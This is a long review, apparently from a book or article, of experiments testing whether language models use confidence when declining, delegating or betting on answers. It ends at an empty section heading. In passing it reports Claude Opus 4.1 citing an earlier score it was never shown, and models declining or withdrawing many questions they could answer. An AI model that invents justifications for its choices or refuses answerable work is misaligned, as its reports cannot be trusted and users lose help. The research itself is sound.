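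Experimenters usually ask the model the same questions twice, first requiring an answer and then allowing it to decline. They then check how well the model's confidence in the first run predicts which questions it declines in the second. They have to measure confidence in the first run because the option to decline takes probability away from the other answers, so low confidence in the second run may simply reflect the decision to decline.

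The prediction normally takes the form of a logistic regression:

probability of declining = 1 / (1 + e^(b × confidence − a)).

The experimenter fits a and b to the refusals. The indifference point is a/b, and a larger 1/b means the model switches more gradually from declining to answering. If a/b is 70 percent and 1/b is 20 percentage points, the model declines half of the questions on which it has 70 percent confidence and 27 percent of those on which it has 90 percent confidence.

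### What four models declined

Kumaran and colleagues at Google DeepMind extended this procedure to four phases in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They took 1,000 questions from SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, and gave each four answer options. One wrong option resembled the right answer, one was less similar and one was unrelated. For example, the options for a question about who won an engineering award included "Golden Gate".

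In the first phase, the models had to pick one of the four options. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered 63.7 percent of the questions correctly. The researchers used the probability of its answer token as a measure of its confidence. The raw probability was too high, so they divided the model's scores for the options by a constant before converting them into probabilities. They chose the constant that made confidence match accuracy most closely on 1,000 other questions. It was 4.1 for GPT-4o and 29.3 for DeepSeek, which was extremely overconfident.

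In the second phase, a fifth option let the models decline to answer. GPT-4o declined 56.6 percent of the questions, got 30.0 percent right and got 13.4 percent wrong, so it was right on 69.1 percent of the questions it answered.

First-phase confidence predicted these refusals far better than the question's difficulty (how often GPT-4o got it right in 20 runs with the options shuffled), how closely Wikipedia articles matched the question, or ten numbers that summarised its wording and topic. When the regression included all of these predictors, confidence had about ten times the standardised effect of any other.

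The other three models behaved similarly, although they differed widely in how often they declined:

| Model | Accuracy when forced | Declined | Accuracy when answering | Forced accuracy on declined questions | Type-2 d′ | Indifference point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 56.6% | 69.1% | 60% | 0.26 | 77% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 27.2% | 57.1% | 50% | 0.18 | 38% |
| Qwen 80B | 65.8% | 43.8% | 71.4% | 59% | 0.35 | 68% |
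| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7% | 82.0% | 76.7% | 66% | 0.30 | 74% |

The fifth and sixth columns are estimates that assume each model was equally accurate in both runs on the questions it chose to answer. The accuracies when answering are calculated from the published percentages of right and wrong answers. The paper gives accuracies of 60.5 percent for Gemma and 73.1 percent for Qwen, which are inconsistent with those percentages. The researchers also tested Llama 3.1 70B but left it out of the analysis because it declined only 4 percent of the questions.

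GPT-4o's indifference point is also uncertain. The 77 percent figure comes from a regression that includes other predictors, but the published coefficients for confidence alone give about 56 percent. The other predictors have so little influence that they should not account for the difference, so 77 percent is best treated as a rough estimate.

### Why accuracy rose so little

GPT-4o declined more than half of the questions, but its accuracy rose by only 5.4 percentage points. It would have got about 60 percent of the declined questions right, not much less than the 69 percent it got right on the rest. This is surprising because Kumaran and colleagues report an area under the ROC curve (AUROC) of 0.90 for its confidence.

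If GPT-4o had answered the same number of questions but chosen the 434 on which it was most confident, its accuracy would have been about 82 percent, based on its AUROC of 0.746 on the main experiment's 1,000 questions. The AUROC of 0.90 reported with the calibration step would imply about 94 percent. Both estimates assume that confidence is normally distributed with equal variance for right and wrong answers. The other models' AUROCs also fell, from between 0.81 and 0.89 with the calibration step to between 0.63 and 0.70 in the main experiment. Sampling error is too small to explain these drops, and the paper does not explain them.

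Most of the remaining gap, between 82 and 69 percent, arises because the refusals followed confidence only loosely. The regression on confidence alone had a pseudo-R² of 0.106, on a scale where 0 means that confidence does not improve the prediction of refusals and 1 means that it predicts them perfectly. The switch from declining to answering was gradual, with a 1/b of about 20 points, so GPT-4o answered many low-confidence questions and declined many high-confidence ones. A rough calculation from the fitted slope and the spread of confidence gives an accuracy of about 72 percent. Chance, imperfect calibration and changed answers could easily account for the remaining three points, from 72 to 69 percent.

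Confidence can therefore be the best available predictor of a model's refusals even if those refusals are poor at catching its errors. "Confidence dominated the alternatives" means only that confidence was a stronger predictor than the alternatives, which were very weak in this experiment.

### A warning and no payoff

The second-phase prompt contained the statement that "some questions may have NO correct answer among the options", although every question had one. It also included an instruction to choose option 5 if no answer seemed clearly correct, and a remark that it was better to be safe than sorry.

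This makes the refusals ambiguous. A model may decline because it has low confidence in its best answer or because it judges all four options to be wrong. The second is a type-1 judgment about the options. Low first-phase confidence would predict either kind of refusal, since a model that finds no good match among the options will usually spread its probability across them.

The prompt also attached no payoff to anything, so there is no correct refusal rate against which to judge the models. If a right answer earned one point, a wrong one lost one and declining earned nothing, GPT-4o would have scored 274 points when forced to answer and only 166 when allowed to decline. Its refusals would have been worthwhile only if a wrong answer lost more than about 1.5 times what a right answer earned. The indifference point of 77 percent therefore describes how GPT-4o responded to this particular warning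 and can't be judged too cautious or too bold. Stating the payoffs may not solve this problem, since *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) reports that models ask for help even when this is certain to lower their score.

### Steering the refusals

Confidence could predict refusals without causing them if something else affects both. In the third phase, Kumaran and colleagues intervened in Gemma 3 27B, an open model whose internal activity they could read and change.

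The researchers started with 50 questions that Gemma had answered correctly with the opt-out available. On 25 of these, Gemma had given its best answer a much higher probability than declining (0.64 against 0.12 on average). On the other 25, the two probabilities were nearly equal (0.29 against 0.27). The researchers subtracted Gemma's average activity on the second group from its average activity on the first. The result was a steering vector, a pattern of activity they could add to the network to push it towards answering or subtract to push it towards declining. They tried the vector at different strengths and layers on 500 other questions.

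Without steering, Gemma declined about 28 percent of the questions. The strongest push towards low confidence raised this to 66.5 percent, and the strongest push towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0 percent, averaged over the layers where steering worked best. Gemma's accuracy on the questions it answered was 59.2 percent with the low-confidence push and 53.7 percent with the high-confidence push. Declining more than nine times as many questions therefore improved accuracy by only 5.5 points.

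The researchers then used mediation analysis to test whether steering had changed Gemma's confidence or the rule it used to turn confidence into a refusal. This method measures how much an intervention changes an intermediate quantity and how strongly that quantity predicts the outcome. They attributed 67.1 percent of the effect to a shift of probability from declining to answering, and 26.2 percent to a change in the rule. Adding each question's difficulty to the analysis raised the first share to 71.0 percent.

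The percentages from this analysis are weaker evidence for the paper's conclusion than they appear. The analysis's main intermediate quantity was the change in the gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of declining. Gemma always gave its most probable response, so it declined whenever declining was more probable than the best answer. Any intervention that changed its refusals therefore had to change the gap, whether or not it involved confidence.

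The steering vector raises the same doubt, because the researchers built it from trials that differed in how strongly Gemma preferred answering to declining. It may represent a readiness to answer rather than an estimate that the answer is right. An experimenter could distinguish these possibilities by building the vector from the first phase, where declining is impossible, and checking whether it also changes verbal confidence in a task without an opt-out. The intervention shows that an internal direction controls Gemma's refusals, but it is weaker evidence that the direction represents confidence.

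### Instructed thresholds

The fourth phase tested whether the models could apply a threshold set by someone else. The prompt told them to silently estimate the probability that their answer was correct, then answer if that probability was above T percent and otherwise choose option 5, which now meant asking an all-knowing model for advice. T ran from 0 to 100 in steps of 10. This prompt no longer suggested that some questions had no right answer, which removed the ambiguity of the second phase.

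GPT-4o declined more often as T rose, and first-phase confidence still predicted which questions it declined. Adding confidence to a regression on T alone raised the pseudo-R² from 0.11 to 0.24, and confidence and T had similar standardised effects. Accuracy on the answered questions rose by about 1.1 points for every ten-point increase in T.

The fitted model also gives the value of T at which GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or decline:

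T = 1.80 × confidence − 97.6 (both in percent).

If GPT-4o had followed the instruction exactly, this value would have equalled its confidence. At 80 percent confidence, it was only 46. With T set at 70, GPT-4o should have answered every question at that confidence level, but the fitted curve implies that it declined about two-thirds of them. It responded to both the threshold and its own confidence, but did not compare them as the prompt instructed.

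For 80 percent confidence, the paper gives values of about 54 for Gemma, 67 for Qwen and 76 for DeepSeek, and describes DeepSeek as essentially well calibrated. These figures appear to leave out the regression's term for difficulty, which is the same as assuming that GPT-4o never gets the question right. At average difficulty, the published coefficients give about 62, 70 and 96, which would make DeepSeek far too willing to answer.

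With the original prompt, Gemma declined fewer than 5 percent of questions until the threshold reached 80. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases of the prompt and chose one that made Gemma decline every question at a threshold of 100. This choice exaggerates how well Gemma follows thresholds in general. It has less bearing on the role of confidence, because the researchers did not choose the prompt for how well confidence predicted refusals.

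This phase also shows why confidence should be measured at baseline. When the researchers instead used GPT-4o's confidence from the fourth phase, it had a correlation of −0.91 with refusals, and T had almost no separate relationship with them. Confidence in the four answers already reflected the effect of the threshold, so most of its strong correlation with refusals was built into the measure.

### A second measure of confidence

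After the first phase, Kumaran and colleagues also showed each model its own answer and asked it to choose one of ten ratings, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The AUROC of this verbal confidence was only 0.53 to 0.60, barely better than chance for Gemma.

Adding it to a regression that already included the corrected answer-token probability still raised the pseudo-R² for free refusals by 0.035 to 0.064, depending on the model. For Gemma, it was the better single predictor. It also improved the fit with instructed thresholds, although by only 0.002 for DeepSeek.

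The researchers suggest that refusals draw on two partly separate signals, one from producing the answer and one from evaluating it. A simpler possibility is that verbal confidence and answer-token probability are two imprecise measures of one internal state. Each would then still improve on the other's prediction of refusals. Their correlations, between 0.32 and 0.43, are low enough to be consistent with considerable measurement error. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.48 between similar measures after averaging by task, model and prompt, but much weaker agreement on individual answers.

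The researchers looked for this internal state in Gemma's activity just before it answered in the first phase. A linear formula applied to that activity accounted for 58 percent of the variation in the corrected probability and 39 percent of the variation in verbal confidence. Once they controlled for the activity, neither measure helped predict the other. The activity also predicted later refusals well beyond what both measures together could explain.

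It is unknown what this extra information represents, but it does not seem to be better knowledge of whether the answer is right. A formula trained to predict correctness from the same activity reached an AUROC of only 0.59, and what it added to the two confidence measures did not help predict refusals. Gemma's refusals therefore depend on something that neither confidence measure captures and that may have little to do with its errors.

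### Delegating to a teammate

In the Delegate Game from *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025), opting out has value because a teammate may answer the question correctly. The model can answer each question itself or pass it to the teammate, and its goal is to maximise the number of questions the team gets right. The prompt begins with 50 earlier questions and shows whether the teammate answered each one correctly.

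This is an opt-out test in which the safe payoff is the teammate's accuracy. If the teammate is right 40 percent of the time, the model should answer whenever its confidence exceeds 40 percent. The prompt does not state that figure, so the model has to infer it from the examples. Ackerman chose this design partly to stop models from imitating how a sensible person would respond to a hard question. The teammate also gives the model a reason to compare its own chance of answering correctly with the teammate's, not just to judge whether the question looks difficult.

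He tested models from six developers on four sets of questions. GPQA has multiple-choice science questions that require reasoning, and SimpleQA has factual questions with short answers. He made the other two sets, a short-answer version of GPQA and a multiple-choice version of SimpleQA, to separate the effect of subject matter from that of format. Each model first answered all the questions without a teammate.

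To test whether the models were using surface cues, Ackerman recorded each question's topic, length, share of non-alphabetic characters and, for GPQA, human difficulty rating. Where a model's token probabilities were available, he also asked it what percentage of college-educated people would know the answer. He then calculated partial correlations, which measure how closely two quantities are related after removing whatever the cues can predict. A model that answered exactly the questions it had got right in the baseline would score close to 1.

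Across 17 models and four question sets, the highest partial correlation between baseline correctness and the decision to answer was 0.3. Many of the correlations were statistically significant, but few models had significant correlations on all four sets. Newer and more capable models generally did better. Neither the subject matter nor the format made a significant difference.

Baseline correctness is a strict standard because a model could act on its confidence and still fail if that confidence didn't predict correctness. The models' token probabilities predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.5 to 0.75. Ackerman therefore also compared delegation with the entropy of the baseline probabilities, which is low when a model puts nearly all its probability on one option and high when it spreads it evenly. For the best model, the partial correlation between entropy and delegation was nearly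 0.5.

These two results may differ because entropy measures whether a model would give the same answer again, not whether the answer is right. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, Yax, Palminteri and colleagues (2026) trained ten open models to predict whether they would answer multiple-choice questions correctly. The predictions followed accuracy on questions close to the training material but followed consistency on more distant ones, so the models predicted they would be right on questions where they reliably chose the same wrong option. If models without this training delegate according to a similar signal, they will delegate questions on which their answers vary and keep those they consistently get wrong.

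### Why the teams did badly

Suppose a model and its teammate can each answer half of the questions, and the teammate's successes are independent of the model's. Delegating at random leaves the team at 50 percent. If the model keeps exactly the questions it can answer and delegates the rest, the team scores 75 percent, so good delegation can make a team much more accurate than either member alone.

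Claude Sonnet 3.5 was the only model whose team outscored its better member, by 5.4 percentage points on GPQA and 8.6 on SimpleQA. Most other teams scored substantially less than their better member would have scored alone.

Ackerman found that nearly all the models delegated more to a better teammate, but some were reluctant to delegate even to one with a perfect record. OpenAI's models were especially inclined to answer for themselves. Many models also used misleading cues, which made up nearly 30 percent of the cues that significantly predicted delegation. For example, several models delegated more questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at these. Together, the cues often predicted delegation as well as entropy or correctness did.

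The models' own explanations were no more reliable. When the prompt allowed Claude Opus 4.1 to explain its choices, it sometimes cited its score on the first 50 questions, although the prompt had not given that score. It cited a score of 22 percent in its explanation for one question and 64 percent in its explanation for another.

Ackerman also tested a version without a teammate, in which the models could pass or answer, gaining a point for a correct answer and losing one for an error. The results were similar, but the models' choices followed their estimates of how hard people would find the questions more closely than in the Delegate Game. In another version, the models first chose whether to answer or delegate, and saw the question again only if they had chosen to answer. The relationship with entropy weakened but generally held, so it does not depend entirely on answers competing with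 the delegation option for the same token.

His interim report, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, shows that the choice of score can affect whether models seem to judge their reasoning better than their factual memory. It covers 11 models and measures how far each one's accuracy on the questions it kept exceeded its baseline accuracy. Eight models improved by more than chance on GPQA, but only two did on SimpleQA. This score was also affected by some models delegating too much or too little on the factual questions, and by others changing right answers to wrong ones. The gap mostly disappeared when the report used the correlation between answering and baseline correctness instead. By that measure, the models recognised which questions they could answer about equally well on both sets, with a maximum correlation of 0.32.

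The newest models in the paper are GPT-5 without extended reasoning and Claude Opus 4.1, both from August 2025, and no replication of the game on later frontier models appears to have been published. *Nudgeability* (2026) examined delegation in more recent models from the Qwen, Gemma, GLM, DeepSeek and MiniMax families. Adding language that expressed confidence or doubt to the prompt changed how often the models delegated, by more than 60 percentage points in the most extreme cases. Whether a model changed its decision on a question was only weakly related to whether it could answer that question correctly unaided. Delegation rates in such tests may therefore depend heavily on the tone of the prompt.

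### When answers change between runs

Both studies score refusals using answers from an earlier run, but the model might have answered differently in the later one. In Ackerman's game, the models changed their baseline answer on nearly 30 percent of the questions they chose to answer, and weaker models changed more often. Answers were also unstable for the four models in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. When GPT-4o could opt out, its most probable choice other than opting out matched its first-phase answer on 82 percent of the questions.

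Such drift makes refusals look less accurate than they are. Suppose a model changes its answer on 30 of 100 questions, and 15 of these changes turn a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse. If the model declined exactly the questions it would now get wrong, it would still appear to have misjudged 15 of the 100 when scored against the baseline.

Models change their answers mostly when they are uncertain. In the second phase of Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, DeepSeek kept its original first choice on 92 percent of the questions it answered but only 67 percent of those it declined. The baseline is therefore least reliable for the declined questions, which are the ones the experimenter most needs it for. The format of the questions also matters. A model that guesses again on a four-option question has at least a 25 percent chance of being right, while a new guess at an obscure name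 is almost certain to be wrong. Ackerman's interim report suggests that this is partly why changes did more harm on SimpleQA.

Removing the questions with changed answers only partly solves the problem. When Ackerman did this, the advantage of newer models shrank but did not disappear. His models gave no answer when they delegated, so he could remove changed answers only from the questions they kept. The removal itself therefore makes the kept questions look more stable than the delegated ones. With multiple-choice questions, an experimenter who can see the token probabilities can avoid this by checking which answer was most probable even when the model declined.

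It also helps to make the two prompts as similar as possible. The first two phases with GPT-4o differed in both the warning about unanswerable questions and the extra option, so either could have changed its answers. Repeating the baseline with slightly different wording would show how much its answers change without an opt-out.

### One strong conclusion and one limited one

Kumaran and colleagues conclude that language models use confidence to control their behaviour, while Ackerman concludes that their metacognition is limited, but the results are more similar than these conclusions suggest. Applying the correlation from Ackerman's interim report to the refusals in Kumaran and colleagues' study, on the same assumption as in the table, gives 0.10 for GPT-4o, 0.07 for Gemma, 0.09 for DeepSeek and 0.13 for Qwen. All four are well below Ackerman's maximum of 0.32, although the comparison is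 rough because the studies used different questions, prompts and models.

Both studies found models whose refusals followed their baseline uncertainty moderately well but their actual errors poorly. GPT-4o's fitted slope corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.4 between confidence and refusals, comparable to the correlation of nearly 0.5 for entropy in Ackerman's best model. Kumaran and colleagues asked whether confidence influences refusals, and a moderate relationship and a successful intervention are good evidence that it does. Ackerman asked how well models use the information they have, and compared their scores with a perfect score and with that of the better member of each team.

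Surface cues had little influence in Kumaran and colleagues' study but rivalled confidence in Ackerman's. One reason may be that the studies measured different cues. The ten numbers that Kumaran and colleagues used to summarise each question captured only 23 percent of the variation in the full description, and their search for matching Wikipedia articles failed for 32 percent of the questions. They also had no equivalent of Ackerman's question about how many college-educated people would know the answer. A model that declined questions it predicted most people would find hard could therefore have passed their controls more easily than Ackerman's.

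The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) cites Ackerman's paper among those suggesting that language models can reflect on their own processing, and contrasts these with studies that find the models' confidence judgments far from effective. Ackerman's results fit both descriptions, because a partial correlation of 0.3 with correctness is clearly above zero but still leaves most errors undetected.

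## Asking a language model to bet on its answer

In a wagering test, the model answers every question, so the experimenter does not need to take missing answers from another run, as in an opt-out test. But a language model receives the stakes as text, and small changes to that text can change the bets even when the answers stay the same.

### A procedure for the test

The experimenter should ask the question and save the answer before mentioning a bet. *MIRROR* (Wang, 2026) instead had 16 models answer a question and stake 1 to 10 points on the answer in the same reply. All of them were more accurate in this format than when they answered freely. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, got 77 percent right with the bet and 50 percent without it. The betting format may have made answers easier to grade, or it may have changed how the models approached the questions. Either way, bets made in the same reply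 may not apply to the answers a model gives when nobody mentions a bet.

The experimenter can offer the bet in the next turn of the same conversation, or copy the question and answer into a new conversation and offer it there. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) examines whether a model forms an estimate of its confidence automatically while answering or only when asked for one. If the estimate forms during answering, a bet in the next turn can draw on it. In a new conversation, the model has to reread the answer, and its bet may depend more on how plausible the answer looks.

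The two settings also differ in whose answer the model appears to be betting on. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models were more confident in answers to exam questions, and worse calibrated, when the answers appeared as their own than when they appeared as the user's. Stakes may therefore be higher in a later turn than in a new conversation where the user supplies the answer. The rating prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* combines features of both settings by presenting the question afresh but telling the model that it gave the answer earlier. An experimenter can measure how much this attribution affects the stake by varying it alone.

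When a model reasons at length before answering, the experimenter must also decide whether to show it that reasoning when asking for the bet. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) asked for a confidence rating in a separate call and included the reasoning in one condition. A model that sees its reasoning may bet on how convincing the argument sounds, but withholding the reasoning removes some of the evidence the model had when it answered.

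The offer itself could read:

> You answered "Lima" to the question above. Choose K or M. With K, you gain 3 points if the answer is right and lose 5 if it is wrong. With M, you gain 1 point if it is right and lose 1 if it is wrong. Score as many points as you can. Reply with one letter.

These payoffs put the threshold at 2/3 for a risk-neutral agent. The prompt states every outcome because offering only a "high" or "low" bet would leave the possible losses unspecified. It also states an aim, since the points alone don't give the model one. It omits words such as "safe" and "confident" because they could lead the model to write what a cautious person would say.

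The experimenter should also vary the letters and the order of the options. If every bet is offered twice, with K as the large stake once and the small stake once, a model that always replies K will take the large stake once per question, so its preference for a letter can't look like confidence. The experimenter should also try several wordings and report the results for all of them, not just the best. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) warns that a confidence threshold chosen under one prompt may not hold under another.

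Experimenters should not tell the model whether it was right until the test is over, and they should ask each question in a separate conversation. A model that has been told it got three chemistry questions wrong can bet less on the fourth because of its record, without assessing its answer. In their study of penalties for wrong answers, Wang and colleagues used a separate grader and did not show its verdicts to the answering model.

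Finally, the experimenter should record the answer-token probability from the first run, before any mention of a bet. In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) recorded this probability for two-choice questions that they also used to test verbal confidence. Across 41 open models, the area under the type-2 ROC curve averaged 0.76 for token probability and 0.57 for verbal confidence. If a model's bets don't separate right answers from wrong ones but its token probabilities do, the model had useful information that did not affect the bets. If neither separates them, the bets may have failed because the model had little information to use.

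### Bets on the model's own answers

There is less evidence on wagering than on opting out. Few studies have had language models bet on their own answers, and those described here depart from this procedure in ways that affect their results.

*Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Pawitan and Holmes, 2025) asked three models from 2024 for betting odds instead of a stake. The models answered 187 questions about cause and effect and named fair odds that each answer was correct. A model that is 75 percent confident should name odds of 3:1. The prompt said that another person could either bet a dollar at the model's odds or force the model to bet a dollar against them. Odds that are wrong in either direction let the other person profit, so the model has a reason to be honest.

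| Model | Share of answers given 1:1 odds | Accuracy at odds of 2 or less | Accuracy at odds above 2 | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55% | 65% | 87% | 0.025 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22% | 63% | 72% | 0.39 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 2% | 44% | 70% | 0.22 |

Odds of 1:1 imply 50 percent confidence, but GPT-4o was right on 68 percent of the questions. With a shorter prompt, it gave 1:1 odds 81 percent of the time, and it then kept 96 percent of its answers when asked to reconsider. Pawitan and Holmes suspect that it misunderstood the odds. Whenever GPT-4 Turbo did not give 1:1, it gave odds below 1, which literally mean that an answer is more likely to be wrong than right. To make the models comparable, the researchers inverted all odds below 1, so 1:3 counted as 3:1. This would have recorded low confidence as high if a model did mean that its answer was probably wrong.

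Only GPT-4o's odds had a significant relationship with accuracy. This is weak evidence that the other models' odds were uninformative, especially for Mistral, which gave low odds on only about nine questions. Mistral got 44 percent of those right and 70 percent of the rest. The 26-point difference would be useful if it were real, but the low-odds group is too small to tell.

Hou and colleagues adapted the artificial-grammar task for 54 open models. The models judged whether strings of letters followed a grammar and bet one or two sweets on each judgment. The example strings stayed visible, so the task did not test memory. The models were right 59.5 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for the people in the original study.

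Thirty-seven models placed the same bet every time, 29 of them low and eight high. They included 15 of the 24 models that classified the strings better than chance. Gemma 3 27B classified 86.7 percent of the strings correctly but always bet low. At the even odds of the human experiment, it would have earned about 0.73 sweets per answer, half of what it would have earned by always betting high.

In a second run, Hou and colleagues labelled the stakes A and B and tried both assignments of letters to amounts. Of the 51 models they retested, 30 chose the same letter on at least 90 percent of their bets, and only seven switched letters to follow the amount on at least 80 percent. The researchers conclude that the constant bets in the first run mostly reflect a preference for a label. This does not explain every case, since 15 of the 36 retested models that had always placed the same bet did not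 favor a letter that strongly. But it does mean that a low bet in the first run cannot be read as a sign of doubt.

The study covers models with up to 141 billion parameters and no proprietary ones, so it doesn't show how the strongest current models would bet. Even odds would be a problem when testing those models too, since a good bettor would nearly always bet high.

Wang's *MIRROR* also uses even odds, so a risk-neutral model should stake all 10 points whenever it is more than 50 percent confident. Wang acknowledges that this rule does not reward models for reporting their exact confidence, but still uses the stakes to calculate calibration error. The error ranges from 0.083 to 0.526 across models. If a stake of 10 counts as 100 percent confidence, a model that is 60 percent confident and correctly stakes all 10 points will look overconfident by 40 percentage points.

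The study's main wagering measure, the "MIRROR gap", is the difference between a model's accuracy when it bets and its accuracy when it answers freely, averaged over subjects. Wang interprets the average gap of 0.17 as overconfidence, and cites a control with matched formats as evidence that the models' behaviour contains a real metacognitive signal. The stakes are not part of the calculation, so a model could produce the same gap while staking 5 points on every answer. The gap can show that the format affects accuracy, but not whether a model bets more when it is right.

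In another experiment, Wang gave models feedback in one subject and then compared their stakes in that subject with their stakes in an unrelated one. For three of the models with a reported score, the difference was zero to four decimal places. This result could come from a model that had learned nothing from the feedback or from one that always placed the same stake.

### Keep, withdraw or bet

Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, tested 20 models, including several from the Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini families, on 524 questions. In five of the six tasks, the model chose an answer, then had to say whether it would keep or withdraw that answer and whether it would bet that the answer was correct. The sample questions don't specify what the model could win or lose, so there is no threshold to compare the bets with.

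The paper's results are based mainly on withdrawals, and only one finding involves bets. It concerns six questions designed to mislead. Seventeen models got all six wrong, kept every answer and bet on every one. This is striking overconfidence, but these models got none of the six right, so their bets on wrong answers can't be compared with bets on right ones.

Cacioli scores withdrawals by subtracting the percentage of right answers a model withdraws from the percentage of wrong answers it withdraws. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest average score, 39.4 points, followed by Claude Haiku 4.5 with 31.6. Eight models averaged at least 15 points. Five others, four of them Gemini models, kept nearly all their answers, right or wrong. DeepSeek R1 withdrew between 91 and 99 percent of its answers, although it got every question right on four of the five tasks.

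The ranking depends on very few errors. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 93.0 points on a task with 88 questions. Its accuracy was 97.7 percent, so it made only two mistakes. The score implies that it withdrew both, along with six of its 86 right answers. If it had kept one of the mistakes, its score on this task would have fallen to 43.0. Assuming all five tasks count equally, its average would have dropped to 29.4 and its rank from first to fifth.

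Cacioli's paper reports a correlation of 0.16 between accuracy and withdrawal score, which suggests that the two measures are almost unrelated, yet it describes the rankings by these measures as largely inverted. To support that description, the paper cites a perfect inversion in Cacioli's earlier study of four models, but that inversion disappeared when Cacioli corrected the grading.

The sixth task did state its payoffs. Before giving an answer, the model chose whether to answer directly for full credit if right, ask for a hint and earn half credit, or decline for a quarter. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 answered directly on 98.6 percent of the questions. Cacioli takes this as a sign that they monitor their answers well without adjusting their strategy. But a model that is more than 50 percent confident should always answer directly, since a hint can earn at most half credit. Claude Sonnet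 4.6's score of 0.91 on this task suggests that answering directly was usually the right choice.

Cacioli acknowledges that the choice between keeping and withdrawing an answer may measure response style as much as monitoring, and that model families may respond differently to the format for reasons unrelated to monitoring. Moving the cutoffs that define the profiles by five percentage points also reclassifies nine or ten of the 20 models. Each model saw each question only once, so the study can't show how stable the models' choices were.

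These doubts affect low scores more than high ones. A model that keeps every answer out of habit scores zero, even if it has a good signal of its errors. A habit that applies equally to every answer cannot produce a reliably positive score, because the model would withdraw right and wrong answers at the same rate. But a habit of withdrawing answers to questions that look difficult could produce one. Neutral labels and stated payoffs would reduce the problem of uniform habits, while the problem of difficult-looking questions requires controls for surface cues.

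### Bets on other models and on events

The clearest relationship between stakes and accuracy comes from a pilot in which models bet on other models' answers. In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, Todasco (2025) had six models answer 100 mathematics and logic questions. Three other models, from the Grok, Mistral and Qwen families, then predicted whether each answer was right. They saw the question and a short description of the model that had answered, but not its name.

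In one condition, they only made predictions. In the other, they also staked between 1 and 100,000 units of an imaginary currency at even odds, starting with a million. Each condition had 5,400 predictions. Accuracy was 79.1 percent without stakes and 81.5 percent with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. The stakes themselves were more informative:

| Stake in coins | Bets | Correct predictions |
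|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 871 | 73.9% |
| 1,001 to 10,000 | 2,249 | 76.0% |
| 10,001 to 40,000 | 2,110 | 89.1% |
| 40,000 or more | 170 | 98.8% |

Even odds worked better here because the models had a budget. Their stakes in a round of 150 predictions could not total more than their balance, so they could not bet the maximum on everything. Such a budget gives even a risk-neutral bettor a reason to put the most money on its safest predictions.

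However, the models' average balance also rose, from 1 million to 4.3 million coins by the start of the fourth and last round, which allowed much larger bets. The models received feedback after every round, and their accuracy rose from 75.3 to 87.2 percent. Large bets could therefore be more accurate partly because more of them came late. This could explain much of the difference in accuracy between small and large bets, but not the 98.8 percent accuracy of the largest bets, which is well above even the final round's average.

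The betting models could also do well just by recognising which model had answered. Four of the six answering models were right at least 90 percent of the time, while the other two were right 22 and 38 percent of the time. Always predicting success for the first four and failure for the other two would have been correct about 86 percent of the time, more often than the bettors were. Todasco notes that Qwen put its large bets on easy questions and strong models. Betting this way is good forecasting, but it requires no information about the bettor's own state.

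The pilot therefore doesn't test whether a model would bet more on its own right answers than on its own wrong ones, especially when the questions look equally hard. It also can't show that betting reveals more than a confidence rating would, because the models in the comparison condition gave only yes-or-no predictions.

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, had models bet on future events. They asked seven models for the probability of each outcome in 366 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting site. In a separate prompt, they gave the models $100 and a market price that implied a probability, and required them to bet on "yes" or "no". A model that believes an event has a 60 percent chance should bet on "yes" if the market price implies 45 percent.

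The researchers measured the models' probabilities both in words and from token probabilities, and told the models to maximise either their winnings or the logarithm of their wealth. No model bet in the direction of its earlier probability more than 79 percent of the time under any combination of measure and goal. Under many combinations, the GPT models bet against it more often than not. When the goal was to maximise the logarithm of wealth, most models' bets were further from the ideal, on average, than if they had bet nothing.

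This is good evidence that a probability from one prompt may not predict a bet in another, but weaker evidence that the models bet against what they believed at the time. The sample betting prompt instructed the models to form their own estimate first, but it also showed the market price, which may have influenced that estimate. A small change in the estimate can reverse a bet. If the market price is 45 percent, a model whose estimate falls from 47 percent in one prompt to 44 percent in the next will switch from "yes" to "no". The models' directions under the two aims had a correlation of about 0.85 to 0.90, which suggests that their estimates when betting were fairly stable but different from the ones they had given earlier.

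To test whether the models could calculate a bet when the probability was obvious, the researchers also offered them bets on a fair coin at prices that implied a 25 or 75 percent chance of heads. A bettor maximising the logarithm of wealth should stake the fraction (p − q)/(1 − q) on "yes", where p is the believed probability and q is the lower market probability. With p at 0.5 and q at 0.25, that is a third of the $100. GPT-4o and the two Gemini models placed the ideal bet every time, while Gemma 2 9B sometimes bet on the wrong side.

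So arithmetic was not the obstacle for the stronger models. But the probability that a fair coin lands heads is known, whereas the models had to estimate the Metaculus probabilities again in the betting prompt. Pal and colleagues could have distinguished a changed estimate from a bad bet by recording the new estimate alongside each bet.

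## Checking that choices follow the payoffs

If an agent is trying to earn as many points as it can and declines a question when the safe option is worth 0.7, its confidence is below 0.7. But if it declines because the prompt mentions declining, or would decline that question whatever the safe option was worth, we can't infer its confidence from that choice. Similarly, a high bet implies confidence above 2/3 only if the agent would bet differently at different odds. Experimenters therefore have to show that choices respond to the payoffs before converting them into probabilities, including when the agent is loss-averse.

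### What unpaid points can mean

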